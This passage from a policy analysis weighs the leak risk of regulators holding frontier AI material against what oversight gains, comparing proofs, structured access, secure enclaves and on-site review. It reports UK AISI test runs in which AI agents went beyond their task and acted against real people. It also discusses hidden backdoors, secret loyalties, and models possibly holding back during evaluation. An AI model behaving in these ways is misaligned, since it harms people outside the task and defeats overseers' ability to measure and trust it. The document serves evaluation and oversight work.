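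The testers took more than 100,000 fake personal and business records out of the three networks, partly by email. The bureau had no tool to stop this and learned of it four days later, while reviewing the incident. The testers also found weak or default passwords on hundreds of accounts and improperly stored login details for classified systems. Staff gave them a widely reused administrator password without checking that they were entitled to it.

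The test did not measure how hard it would be to break in from outside. The bureau accepted all 13 recommendations and said it was working on them, so its defences may have improved since. Still, the result is worrying for anyone whose confidential files the bureau holds, because hackers working for China had read some of its email less than two years earlier.

Later reports were less dramatic. Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an audit of the department's program for letting outside researchers report security flaws. The program left out some internet-accessible systems, and the department did not always fix reported flaws properly or on time. In January 2026 the inspector general completed an evaluation of how the International Trade Administration, another Commerce bureau, handles cyber incidents. The department objected to publishing it, so Commerce OIG's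 *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration’s Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2026) is only a short public notice. The bureau said it had acted on the findings, which the notice omits.

There is less evidence about NIST itself. Commerce OIG's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management Hinder the Department’s Enterprise Cybersecurity*, from December 2024, found that NIST did not consistently control or thoroughly test changes to the system behind the department's security monitoring. The auditors still judged that system relatively secure. In 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, the inspector general also criticised NIST for poor planning and processing in running the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software flaws. That criticism reflects badly on NIST's management but doesn't show that NIST leaks secrets.

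NIST's laboratories also have unreliable power and climate control, which would be a drawback if it ever had to run large models on site. CAISI has published advice on preparing for security incidents during the training and testing of advanced models, so its staff evidently know the subject, but no public audit appears to cover the systems where they keep developers' material.

### Fewer people to do the work

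CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. It helps other civilian agencies find flaws and recover from attacks, so its staff losses weaken them too. The government has also lost the Cyber Safety Review Board's public investigations of major breaches.

The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress has since renewed it only temporarily. Company lawyers may hesitate to approve a long-term information-sharing arrangement while the law that protects it keeps coming up for renewal.

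Officials in the office of the Commerce Department's chief information officer told the inspector general that they were managing a 35% staffing shortfall. GAO has also asked the department to analyse what cybersecurity staff it needs, and reports that Commerce expected to finish the necessary work by December 20, 2026.

Executive Order 14409 was partly meant to strengthen these defences. The order, published in the Federal Register, directs officials to expand programmes that use AI for cyber defence and to help agencies, states and small infrastructure operators get suitable tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service lists several tasks due by July 2, 2026, including finding grant money for research on using AI to detect flaws.

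The order also called for more hiring through the U.S. Tech Force, a recruitment scheme launched in December 2025. Defense One (2026) reported that the scheme had brought in just 10 people by late May. There is little public evidence so far that the order has made any agency harder to break into.

### What is public in Britain, Europe and the states

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and no detailed public audit appears to cover the systems on which it tests models. The nearest evidence is about the British government as a whole. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical systems. About a third of government cybersecurity posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff.

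In 2022, the EU's auditors found that EU institutions were not well enough prepared for the cyber threats they faced. A 2023 regulation requires the institutions, including the European Commission, to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents to a central team. Neither the audit nor the regulation shows how well the Commission's AI Office protects the unredacted reports that developers send it.

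There is even less evidence about agencies in the American states. California's auditor has long listed information security as a high-risk issue for the state government, but that is little evidence about the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Department of Financial Services has written demanding cybersecurity rules for banks, so its staff should understand good security, although the OCC also supervised banks' security and still lost their secrets.

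### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used measure of developers' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and $1,000 |
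| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services on ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable intelligence services on their top priorities | A thousand people, several years and $1 billion |

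The difference between level 3 and level 4 matters most for Chinese espionage. A company at level 3 should be able to stop a ransomware gang but could still lose its models to an intelligence service that made a normal effort. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

Not all companies report where they stand on this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls along with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers from its target, so it was aiming for roughly level 3, except for the hardest insider cases.

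Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends that the whole industry apply RAND's level 2 to models that could give significant help with cyberattacks and level 4 to those that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for models that reach those capabilities, so they do not show what protection Google's models have now. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes security measures without placing the company on RAND's scale.

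*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), found that leading companies drew on a patchwork of standards and used different thresholds for tightening security. Developers racing one another may also see security as an expense that slows them down. A company pays the full cost of protecting its models, but the public would bear much of the harm if a thief misused them.

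Some outsiders are much harsher. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) quotes a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that calls leading developers "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Gladstone describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and thinks Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including model weights. The public cannot check most of this. Arnold, a political scientist, also argues for strict government control of the riskiest models and picked evidence to support that case.

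Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that companies cannot protect unreleased models without the government's help. If they are right, keeping the government at a distance would protect developers from leaks by officials but might leave them more exposed to foreign spies.

### Thefts and leaks at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022. Ding got around Google's checks by pasting text into the notes app on a company laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. The main uploads went on for about a year. Meanwhile, Ding was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though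 Ding was at work there.

Google has some of the best security engineers in the world, but it took more than a year and a half to notice that Ding, an insider, was using an office app to take files. It caught Ding in December 2023 after noticing a further upload. The files described the systems for training models and did not include the weights of a leading model. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

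In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The public did not learn of the breach until July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives had told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government and no customer information had been stolen.

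Companies also make careless mistakes. In 2025 an xAI employee published a digital key that gave access to dozens of private models, some of them unreleased, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. The key still worked about two months after a security firm had warned the employee. That July a member of the Department of Government Efficiency made nearly the same mistake, publishing another key to xAI's models.

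In March 2026, Anthropic left draft documents about its unreleased Mythos model where anyone could find them. It then accidentally published some of its own code. In April, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed the model's online address. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems. The users reportedly wanted to play with the model, and nobody has said that they copied its weights. A spy who got in the same way could at least have learned what the model could do.

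### How to make developers meet a standard

Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of American security rules, for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to see what might work for AI. They outline four options:

- Congress passes a law that makes developers of high-risk models meet security standards, with inspections, penalties and simulated attacks by government testers. This offers the most security and puts the largest burden on companies.
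- The government buys AI only from developers that meet its standards. Companies that don't need federal business can ignore the rules.
- Developers set up their own body to certify one another's security. They may accept rules they helped to write, but they may also write weak ones.
- Companies regulate themselves, with the government offering intelligence, technical help and checks on staff. This is the cheapest option for companies and improves security only where they choose to take part.

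Their strongest evidence comes from checks on organizations that had assessed their own security. For years the Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. The health department found similarly widespread failings once it began checking hospitals and insurers that had assessed themselves. Developers' descriptions of their own security deserve the same caution.

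Checking developers' security creates a new risk. Under the first option, developers would send their security plans to a new version of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would then hold several companies' plans at once. CISA held chemical plants' security plans in the same way, under one of the seven programmes that Mitch and colleagues studied. An enforcement scheme could still make developers safer overall, but it would need better-defended computers than the export bureau had when its own inspector general attacked them.

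Agencies already have security standards and independent auditors, but FISMA imposes little penalty on agencies that fail to meet the standards. A contractor that ignores security rules can lose its government business, whereas the Commerce Department would still be responsible for export controls, so auditors can report the same weakness there year after year.

### How the two compare

Developers can pay specialists much more than government can and have less trouble hiring them. The NSA has a great deal of expertise, but a civilian office may have to rely on a short-staffed department. The developers' advantage is probably largest over small bodies such as CAISSI and the state offices.

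Agencies and developers have both missed thefts for months. The export bureau failed a planned test, while Google missed a real insider who knew its systems, so the two cases are too different to show which side monitors better. Developers have more freedom to install new tools quickly. Many of the Commerce Department's software systems are more than thirty years old, and their suppliers no longer support them.

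**Exposure.** A developer holds far more material worth stealing than an agency does, including model weights, training methods and years of internal messages. Its computers also have to be connected to the internet to serve customers. An agency usually holds a small part of this material for a limited time, but may store it on the same network as email and other everyday work.

Officials who leak secrets risk prison, while AI researchers are used to publishing their results and changing employers. Developers have been tightening security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and blocked most internet connections from important systems.

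The comparison also depends on the attacker, because a badly defended agency adds the most risk against attackers whom the developer could have stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal gang has a 5% chance of stealing a secret from a developer and a 30% chance of stealing it from an agency. If the two risks are independent, giving the agency a copy raises the chance of theft from 5% to 33.5%. If an intelligence service making its greatest effort has a 90% chance against the developer and a 95% chance against the agency, the copy raises the chance from 90% to 99.5%, again assuming independence.

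Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation. Agencies may also look worse than developers simply because they have to disclose more. FISMA requires them to tell Congress about major incidents, and inspectors general publish many of their findings, but OpenAI was able to keep its 2023 breach quiet. Developers also commission attacks on their own systems, but they rarely publish the results in as much detail as the Commerce Department's inspector general did. A similar test of the system that will hold a developer's material, with the results shown to that developer, would be much better evidence than a department-wide score.

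## How can a regulator learn what it needs while holding less?

A regulator can examine a model quite thoroughly without keeping a copy of it. Its staff can question the model on the developer's own servers, read documents at the developer's offices, or use technology that checks a claim without revealing the data behind it. Each method leaves the government with less for a thief to steal, but usually makes the regulator depend more on the company it is examining.

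| Option | What the examiner sees | What the government stores | What an intruder could take | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or yes-or-no statement | The developer's own conclusion | A short document | The conclusion | Any independent check |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A result, with proof that it is correct | Test questions and results | The same | Freedom to explore; the developer sees the questions |
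| Structured access | Answers, and sometimes parts of the model's internals | Questions, answers and login details | The same, plus use of the model until the developer closes the account | Certainty about which model is answering |
| Secure hardware | Results that both sides agreed to release | Test questions and results | The same | Freedom to explore |
| On-site review | Documents, and possibly all of the model's internals | Notes and a report | The same | Some independence from the host; easy rechecking |
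| Outside assessor | A verdict, while the assessor sees the detail | The verdict | The verdict, or the detail if the intruder robs the assessor | Some of the government's own expertise |
| Copy on a classified system | The whole model | The weights | The whole model | Outside scrutiny |

### Statements and proofs

The least revealing thing a developer can give a regulator is an attestation, a formal statement that something is true. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A thief would learn almost nothing from such a statement. Knowingly lying to a US agency is a crime, so a regulator has some reason to believe an attestation. But a company can honestly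 report that its tests found no danger even if the tests were poor.

A zero-knowledge proof replaces some of that trust with mathematics. It convinces someone that a calculation came out a certain way without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many of 200 multiple-choice questions about hacking a model answers correctly:

1. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, and gives it to the regulator. Anyone who changed the weights later would no longer match the fingerprint.
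2. The regulator sends the questions, and the developer runs the model on them.
3. The developer's computer rewrites the run as a huge set of equations. It then produces a proof that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and satisfy all the equations.
4. The regulator's computer checks the proof, usually within seconds. The method relies on random challenges, which a developer that had cheated would almost certainly fail.

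Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that took 803 seconds on a single data-centre chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, with about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, 200 questions of that length would take the chip about 45 hours, and leading models are much larger. Proving one step of a common kind of further training takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

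Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove how well a model performs on a 512-token passage. Proving time rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations that the proof covers. Xia and colleagues also list a result from the company Attestable, whose system handles 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip. That would be fast enough for much ordinary testing. They warn that such figures are not directly comparable, because the systems use different hardware and security levels. Still, proving time may soon stop being the main obstacle.

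Some faster ways to verify a model's calculations keep less of the model secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only a sample of the calculation. An earlier zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the lighter method took 5.8 milliseconds to lock in its record of a run. However, each check shows the examiner a few of the model's weights, and many checks could reveal a lot of them.

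Even a perfect proof establishes less than a regulator usually wants to know. It shows that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the questions were any good. The developer also has to run the questions itself, so it sees them and could train its next model to do well on them.

### Questioning a model on the developer's servers

Under structured access, the weights stay with the developer and the examiner uses the model through a controlled connection. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels. At the lowest, often called black-box access, examiners can only send requests and read the answers. At the middle level, they can also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can retrain the model on their own data. At the highest, white-box access, they can study and alter everything inside the model.

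An intruder in the agency's network could take the examiners' questions, the model's answers and any notes. Stolen logins might be worse, because the intruder could use an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off, until the developer closed the account. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, and records of who did what.

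Deeper access can also reveal the model itself. An examiner may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities alone, and in the worst case someone with full access could reconstruct some of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests an interface that lets examiners run almost any test on the internals but not copy them. Examiners could write their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Developers would need a way to object to requests that might expose the weights, and someone would have to settle the disputes.

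A test can cause harm even when the government doesn't hold the model's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute can switch off developers' cyber filters, and in one exercise it tested seven models over 122 runs with the filters off and internet access on. In a small number of runs, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of them around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its tests.

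Short visits reduce exposure but make examinations less thorough. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time examiners can try known techniques but can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed. The institute cannot insist on more time because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share models.

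### Does deeper access find more?

Casper and colleagues argue that examiners who can only ask questions will miss serious problems. A model accepts so many inputs that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction, so examiners can easily miss a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Examiners limited to questions also can't distinguish the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it, and a developer that knows the questions can fix those answers and leave the underlying flaw. With access to the internals, examiners can search for failures automatically and retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities that don't normally appear.

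*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and notes that it carries less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more than that.

Later experiments support both sides. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator look for the behaviours. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts and did not look inside the model being tested. Tools that examined the models' internals helped less. On one of the easier groups of models they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%, and one of these tools made the investigator worse overall.

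That result is evidence against always demanding full access, but the investigator was a fairly small AI model that sometimes failed to use the evidence its tools had found, and a skilled person might do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a limited part of a model worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. Those seven had first passed a check that they showed their hidden behaviour clearly, so they may have been easier than the rest.

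How useful access is also depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit. When the auditor had to detect a developer passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive. For measuring unfair treatment of two groups, extra queries and computing power mattered more. For detecting lies by large language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit. The first two experiments used small, simple models, so their results may not carry over to leading models.

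An agency that mainly wants to know what a model can do should therefore start by questioning it with the safeguards off. If the agency suspects that someone has planted a backdoor or tampered with the answers, it needs to inspect the model's internals. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, concludes that black-box testing alone seems insufficient for national security needs. But a developer can let the agency retrain the model and inspect its internals on the developer's own machines, so needing deeper access is not by itself a reason to take a copy.

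### Running the test inside a protected chip

Structured access leaves each side exposed to the other. The developer sees the government's questions, and the examiner can't be sure which model is answering them. Secure hardware tries to solve both problems with an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read. A test would run like this:

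1. The developer and the examiner agree on the software that will run the test and on what it may release.
2. One of them starts an enclave, often on a rented cloud computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that lasts only as long as the session.
3. The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. It signs the fingerprints with a secret key that depends on numbers the manufacturer built into it.
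4. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on.
5. The developer sends in the model and the examiner sends in the questions, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, with the UK institute and Anthropic. The trial put no real secrets at risk because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving the code, even though everyone was on the same call.

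*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a compressed model with 8 billion parameters. Running it in an enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which was also about 100 times faster. The enclave did not support graphics chips, and using ordinary processors instead raised the cost about 22-fold, while the enclave itself roughly doubled it.

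Chips that do support both have removed most of that overhead. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a computing overhead below 5% in the first such test of a company's private model. AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's government testing institute ran its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says this protection is particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

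But the testers had to trust Google more than the basic design requires. They could not inspect all of its code, because rewriting the private parts would have taken too much work. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the chip's signed statement. A regulator would do better to use a cloud that the developer does not control. The model also fitted on one graphics chip, whereas a leading model needs many, and Trask and colleagues leave the use of multiple chips to future work.

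Enclaves can also fail. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so an agency would still have to guard the building. Schnabl and colleagues note that repeating a test on several manufacturers' chips makes the result easier to trust, but also means a thief needs to break only one of the chips to steal the model.

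NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind, so CAISSI's parent institute may soon have some experience with them.

### Sending examiners to the secrets

Besides models, a regulator wants access to internal risk assessments, incident logs and the staff who wrote them. These are all at the developer's offices, where examiners can read the documents in a supervised room without taking copies. Banks won a similar arrangement from their regulators in July 2026. Examiners at a developer would leave with mostly their notes and what they remember. This limit protects a long file of security plans well, but it doesn't protect a training method that fits in one sentence.

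Casper and colleagues argue that visiting examiners need not be riskier than the developer's own employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a response from more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. The next month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

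A government examiner could be in a stronger position than these evaluators if a law guaranteed access and the right to report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Inspectors can grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so the commission reassigns them after some years.

### How nuclear inspectors handle secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has faced the same problem for decades. It has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues. The agency's standard agreement, from the early 1970s, allows it to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a country considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings in that country instead of taking them to headquarters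 in Vienna. When inspectors collect dust to look for traces of uranium, the agency labels the samples with codes so that the laboratories analysing them do not know which country they came from. An AI testing office could likewise use codes in place of developers' names.

In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA also worked on a device that would measure plutonium from a warhead and show only a green or a red light. As with an enclave, the owners had to trust that the device would not leak the design, and the inspectors had to trust that nobody had rigged it. The three parties developed prototypes but never used one in a real inspection.

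The IAEA has lost information too. In 2012 hackers published the contact details of more than a hundred nuclear experts, taken from an old server that the agency said it had already shut down. Its confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists on the day member states receive them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspection team in Iraq for its own spying. AI developers might similarly fear that the NSA would use a regulator's inspections to spy on them.

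Limits on what inspectors could see also helped Iraq hide a weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran the programme partly in other buildings at the same complex. A new agreement in 1997 let inspectors go to more places but allowed the host country to cover sensitive equipment during visits. An AI regulator that examines only the models and documents a developer chooses to show it could be fooled in the same way.

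### Outside assessors and classified copies

The Federation of American Scientists proposes letting MIT Lincoln Laboratory and federally funded centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University check the government's assessments. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that another layer of checking takes time and resources, but considers this manageable, partly because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department.

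These centres are also targets. In April 2024 MITRE disclosed that a foreign state's hackers had broken into one of its unclassified research networks that January. They exploited flaws in a remote-access product from Ivanti. An intruder got into CISA's chemical security tool through an Ivanti product the same month. MITRE later connected the intrusion into its network to a group that the security firm Mandiant links to China.

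Using an assessor limits the number of places where secrets can be stolen only if the assessor, and not the agency, holds the detailed records. If the assessor keeps the test records and sends the NSA a short verdict, there is still one store on the government's side, but there are two if both keep everything.

Keeping a copy of the weights on a classified system with no internet connection is the option that puts the most in government hands. Such copies already exist, though for government use rather than testing. In 2024 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The next year OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

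A copy of a model's weights lets officials run secret tests as often as they like without the developer watching. Keeping the copy on an isolated system should keep out most hackers, though not a disloyal employee. But the agency needs enough chips to run a leading model, and staff who know how to do it. The developer's engineers could help only if they had security clearances. People without clearances would have to accept the agency's conclusions without seeing the evidence. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a British research programme to find better ways to protect weights.

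### Rules for whatever the agency keeps

Every option leaves some records with the government, but routine practices such as deleting files promptly can limit what a thief gets. Suppose an agency evaluates 20 models a year and creates one file for each. It would hold about 100 files at any time if it kept each for five years, but only about three if it deleted each after 60 days.

Quick deletion helps less against an intruder who stays. An intruder who stayed for 21 months, as the one in the Comptroller's email did, would see about 35 new files arrive. The total exposed would be about 38 files with quick deletion and 135 without it.

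Federal law requires US agencies to keep records until a schedule approved by the National Archives allows their destruction, and agencies must not destroy a file that someone has already requested under FOIA. Deletion can also hide an agency's own mistakes. An agency could instead leave the full transcripts with the developer and keep only a digital fingerprint of them. If an investigator needs the transcripts later, the agency can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered them.

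Four other rules would have limited the damage in cases from earlier sections:

- **Separate stores.** Each developer's files should have their own encryption key, so that one compromised account does not open them all. At the Comptroller's office, one account could open the mailboxes of many officials.
- **Named readers.** Only people working on an evaluation should be able to open its files. The examiner who forwarded emails from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had files from examinations they were not working on.
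- **Shared logs.** The agency should record who opens each file and send the developer a copy of the record as it goes. An intruder could then not erase the evidence by attacking the agency alone, and the developer might notice something odd first.
- **Early warning.** The agency should tell the developer as soon as it suspects a breach, without first working out whose files the intruder saw, as banking regulators may. A developer that hears earlier can change its passwords and fix the weaknesses described in the stolen files.

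None of these rules needs new technology, but someone has to enforce them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose CAISSI wants to know whether an unreleased model could break into a water company's control systems with little human help. The evaluation would involve four kinds of sensitive material: the model with its safeguards off, any working attack code it writes, the government's test and the final score.

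A statement from the developer might be enough for a small update to an older model. For a much more capable model, CAISSI could begin with structured access, using a replica of a control system that contains only publicly known flaws. The replica should have no route to the internet, given what happened in Britain. The attack code would stay on the developer's servers, and CAISSI would keep the score, the test settings and a fingerprint of the transcripts.

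If the model did surprisingly badly, the examiners could visit the developer to check whether it was incapable or holding back. They would retrain the model slightly on the developer's machines and see whether its score jumped. If the model did well, they would read the transcripts on site to check that it had not merely exploited a fault in the replica.

The problem is harder if officials want a test to include a flaw that only the intelligence agencies know about, because they could not let the developer see it. Bringing in such knowledge is one of the main advantages of government testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. An enclave could in principle hide the flaw from the developer and the model from the government, but the 2026 trials ran a fairly small model on a single chip, not a leading model attacking a network of simulated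 machines.

For now, the agency would probably need either a classified room at the developer's site, staffed by people with clearances, or a temporary copy of the model on an isolated government system. The room is safer for the weights. If part of the test requires a copy, the NSA could run that part, record the result and wipe the weights within days, with someone from the developer watching.

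## Does the risk of leaks outweigh the case for oversight?

The risk of leaks is a good reason not to give an ordinary agency a copy of a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse officials summaries, test results or supervised access. Most of that material is less useful to a thief, and officials have few other ways to learn what an unreleased model can do. The public debate seldom separates sharing weights from these more limited kinds of access. Critics of reporting often warn about theft in general, and several supporters have not discussed how agencies would store what they receive.

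### Critics who expect thieves to get the files

About three weeks after President Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, the think tank Brookings published one of the fullest arguments against collecting the information. *How the White House’s AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) objects to the order's requirements that developers report how they protect their model weights and that owners of large computing clusters report the clusters' locations and computing power.

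The commentary compares a developer to a jeweller, whose shop is secure partly because thieves have to guess at its defences. It argues that a database of developers' defences would give hackers a "roadmap", and that a list of clusters would give an enemy targets for an attack on American computing. It cites the data theft from the Office of Personnel Management and a breach in Maine that exposed data on about 1.3 million people, nearly the state's whole population. It accepts that the tax agency needs taxpayers' records but sees "no inherent need" for detailed federal databases on private AI models. It concludes that the government should expect foreign states to steal whatever companies report, and should therefore ask only for very general information.

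Governments are sensible to expect theft, but very general information may be useless to them. An official can't judge a developer's security from a report that it "uses strong access controls". Good defences should also survive some disclosure. Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key. Locks and networks fall short of that ideal, so a detailed description still helps a thief, but a regulator needs to know if a company's security depends on keeping such details secret.

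Trade associations raised the danger of leaks in October 2024, when they commented on the Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly reports. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by the software industry group SIIA, mentions "recent breaches affecting government-held information" and asks the department to keep the reports in an isolated system. It also objects to sending the reports by email, because if an official receives an encrypted file and its password in the same inbox, anyone who breaks into that inbox gets both.

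CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asks the department to spell out its security rules, collect less and find a safer channel than email, which it says would "foster trust between BIS and the private sector". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would have run the scheme.

The bureau promised in its Federal Register notice (2024) to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act. It also tried to prevent at least one kind of leak by advising people who submitted confidential comments to scan a paper copy of the redacted version, so that nobody could recover the hidden text. But the associations were right about email. When the Commerce Department's inspector general later staged an attack on the bureau, the testers emailed out some of the fake records.

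### Supporters who say officials are working blind

Other groups wanted the same bureau to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asked for raw data from red-team tests and for notice within a week of any unforeseen dangerous abilities being found, in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024).

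The institute wants raw data because averages can hide the worst results. Suppose 100 biologists test how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the average improvement over other methods is 10%. Ten of them may have seen a 20% improvement, and an attacker needs only one method that works. But raw data from such a test might include the method itself, and none of the institute's five recommendations covers how the bureau should protect it.

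*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the same gap. The author welcomes the bill, which would let the Energy Department demand model weights, and argues that without compulsory disclosure the government "can't confidently know what capabilities are being created" inside companies. The post suggests two improvements to the bill, but neither addresses theft. That omission is odd because MIRI fears that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and a system that dangerous would be no safer if it were stolen.

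Senator Hawley made a similar case for the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), saying that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported".

Some developers agree that the government needs to see more. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, OpenAI wrote that effective governance "requires visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving". According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal would make government testing compulsory before release but would not let the testers block a model. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic went further, proposing that the government be able to stop or reverse the release of a model that fails testing.

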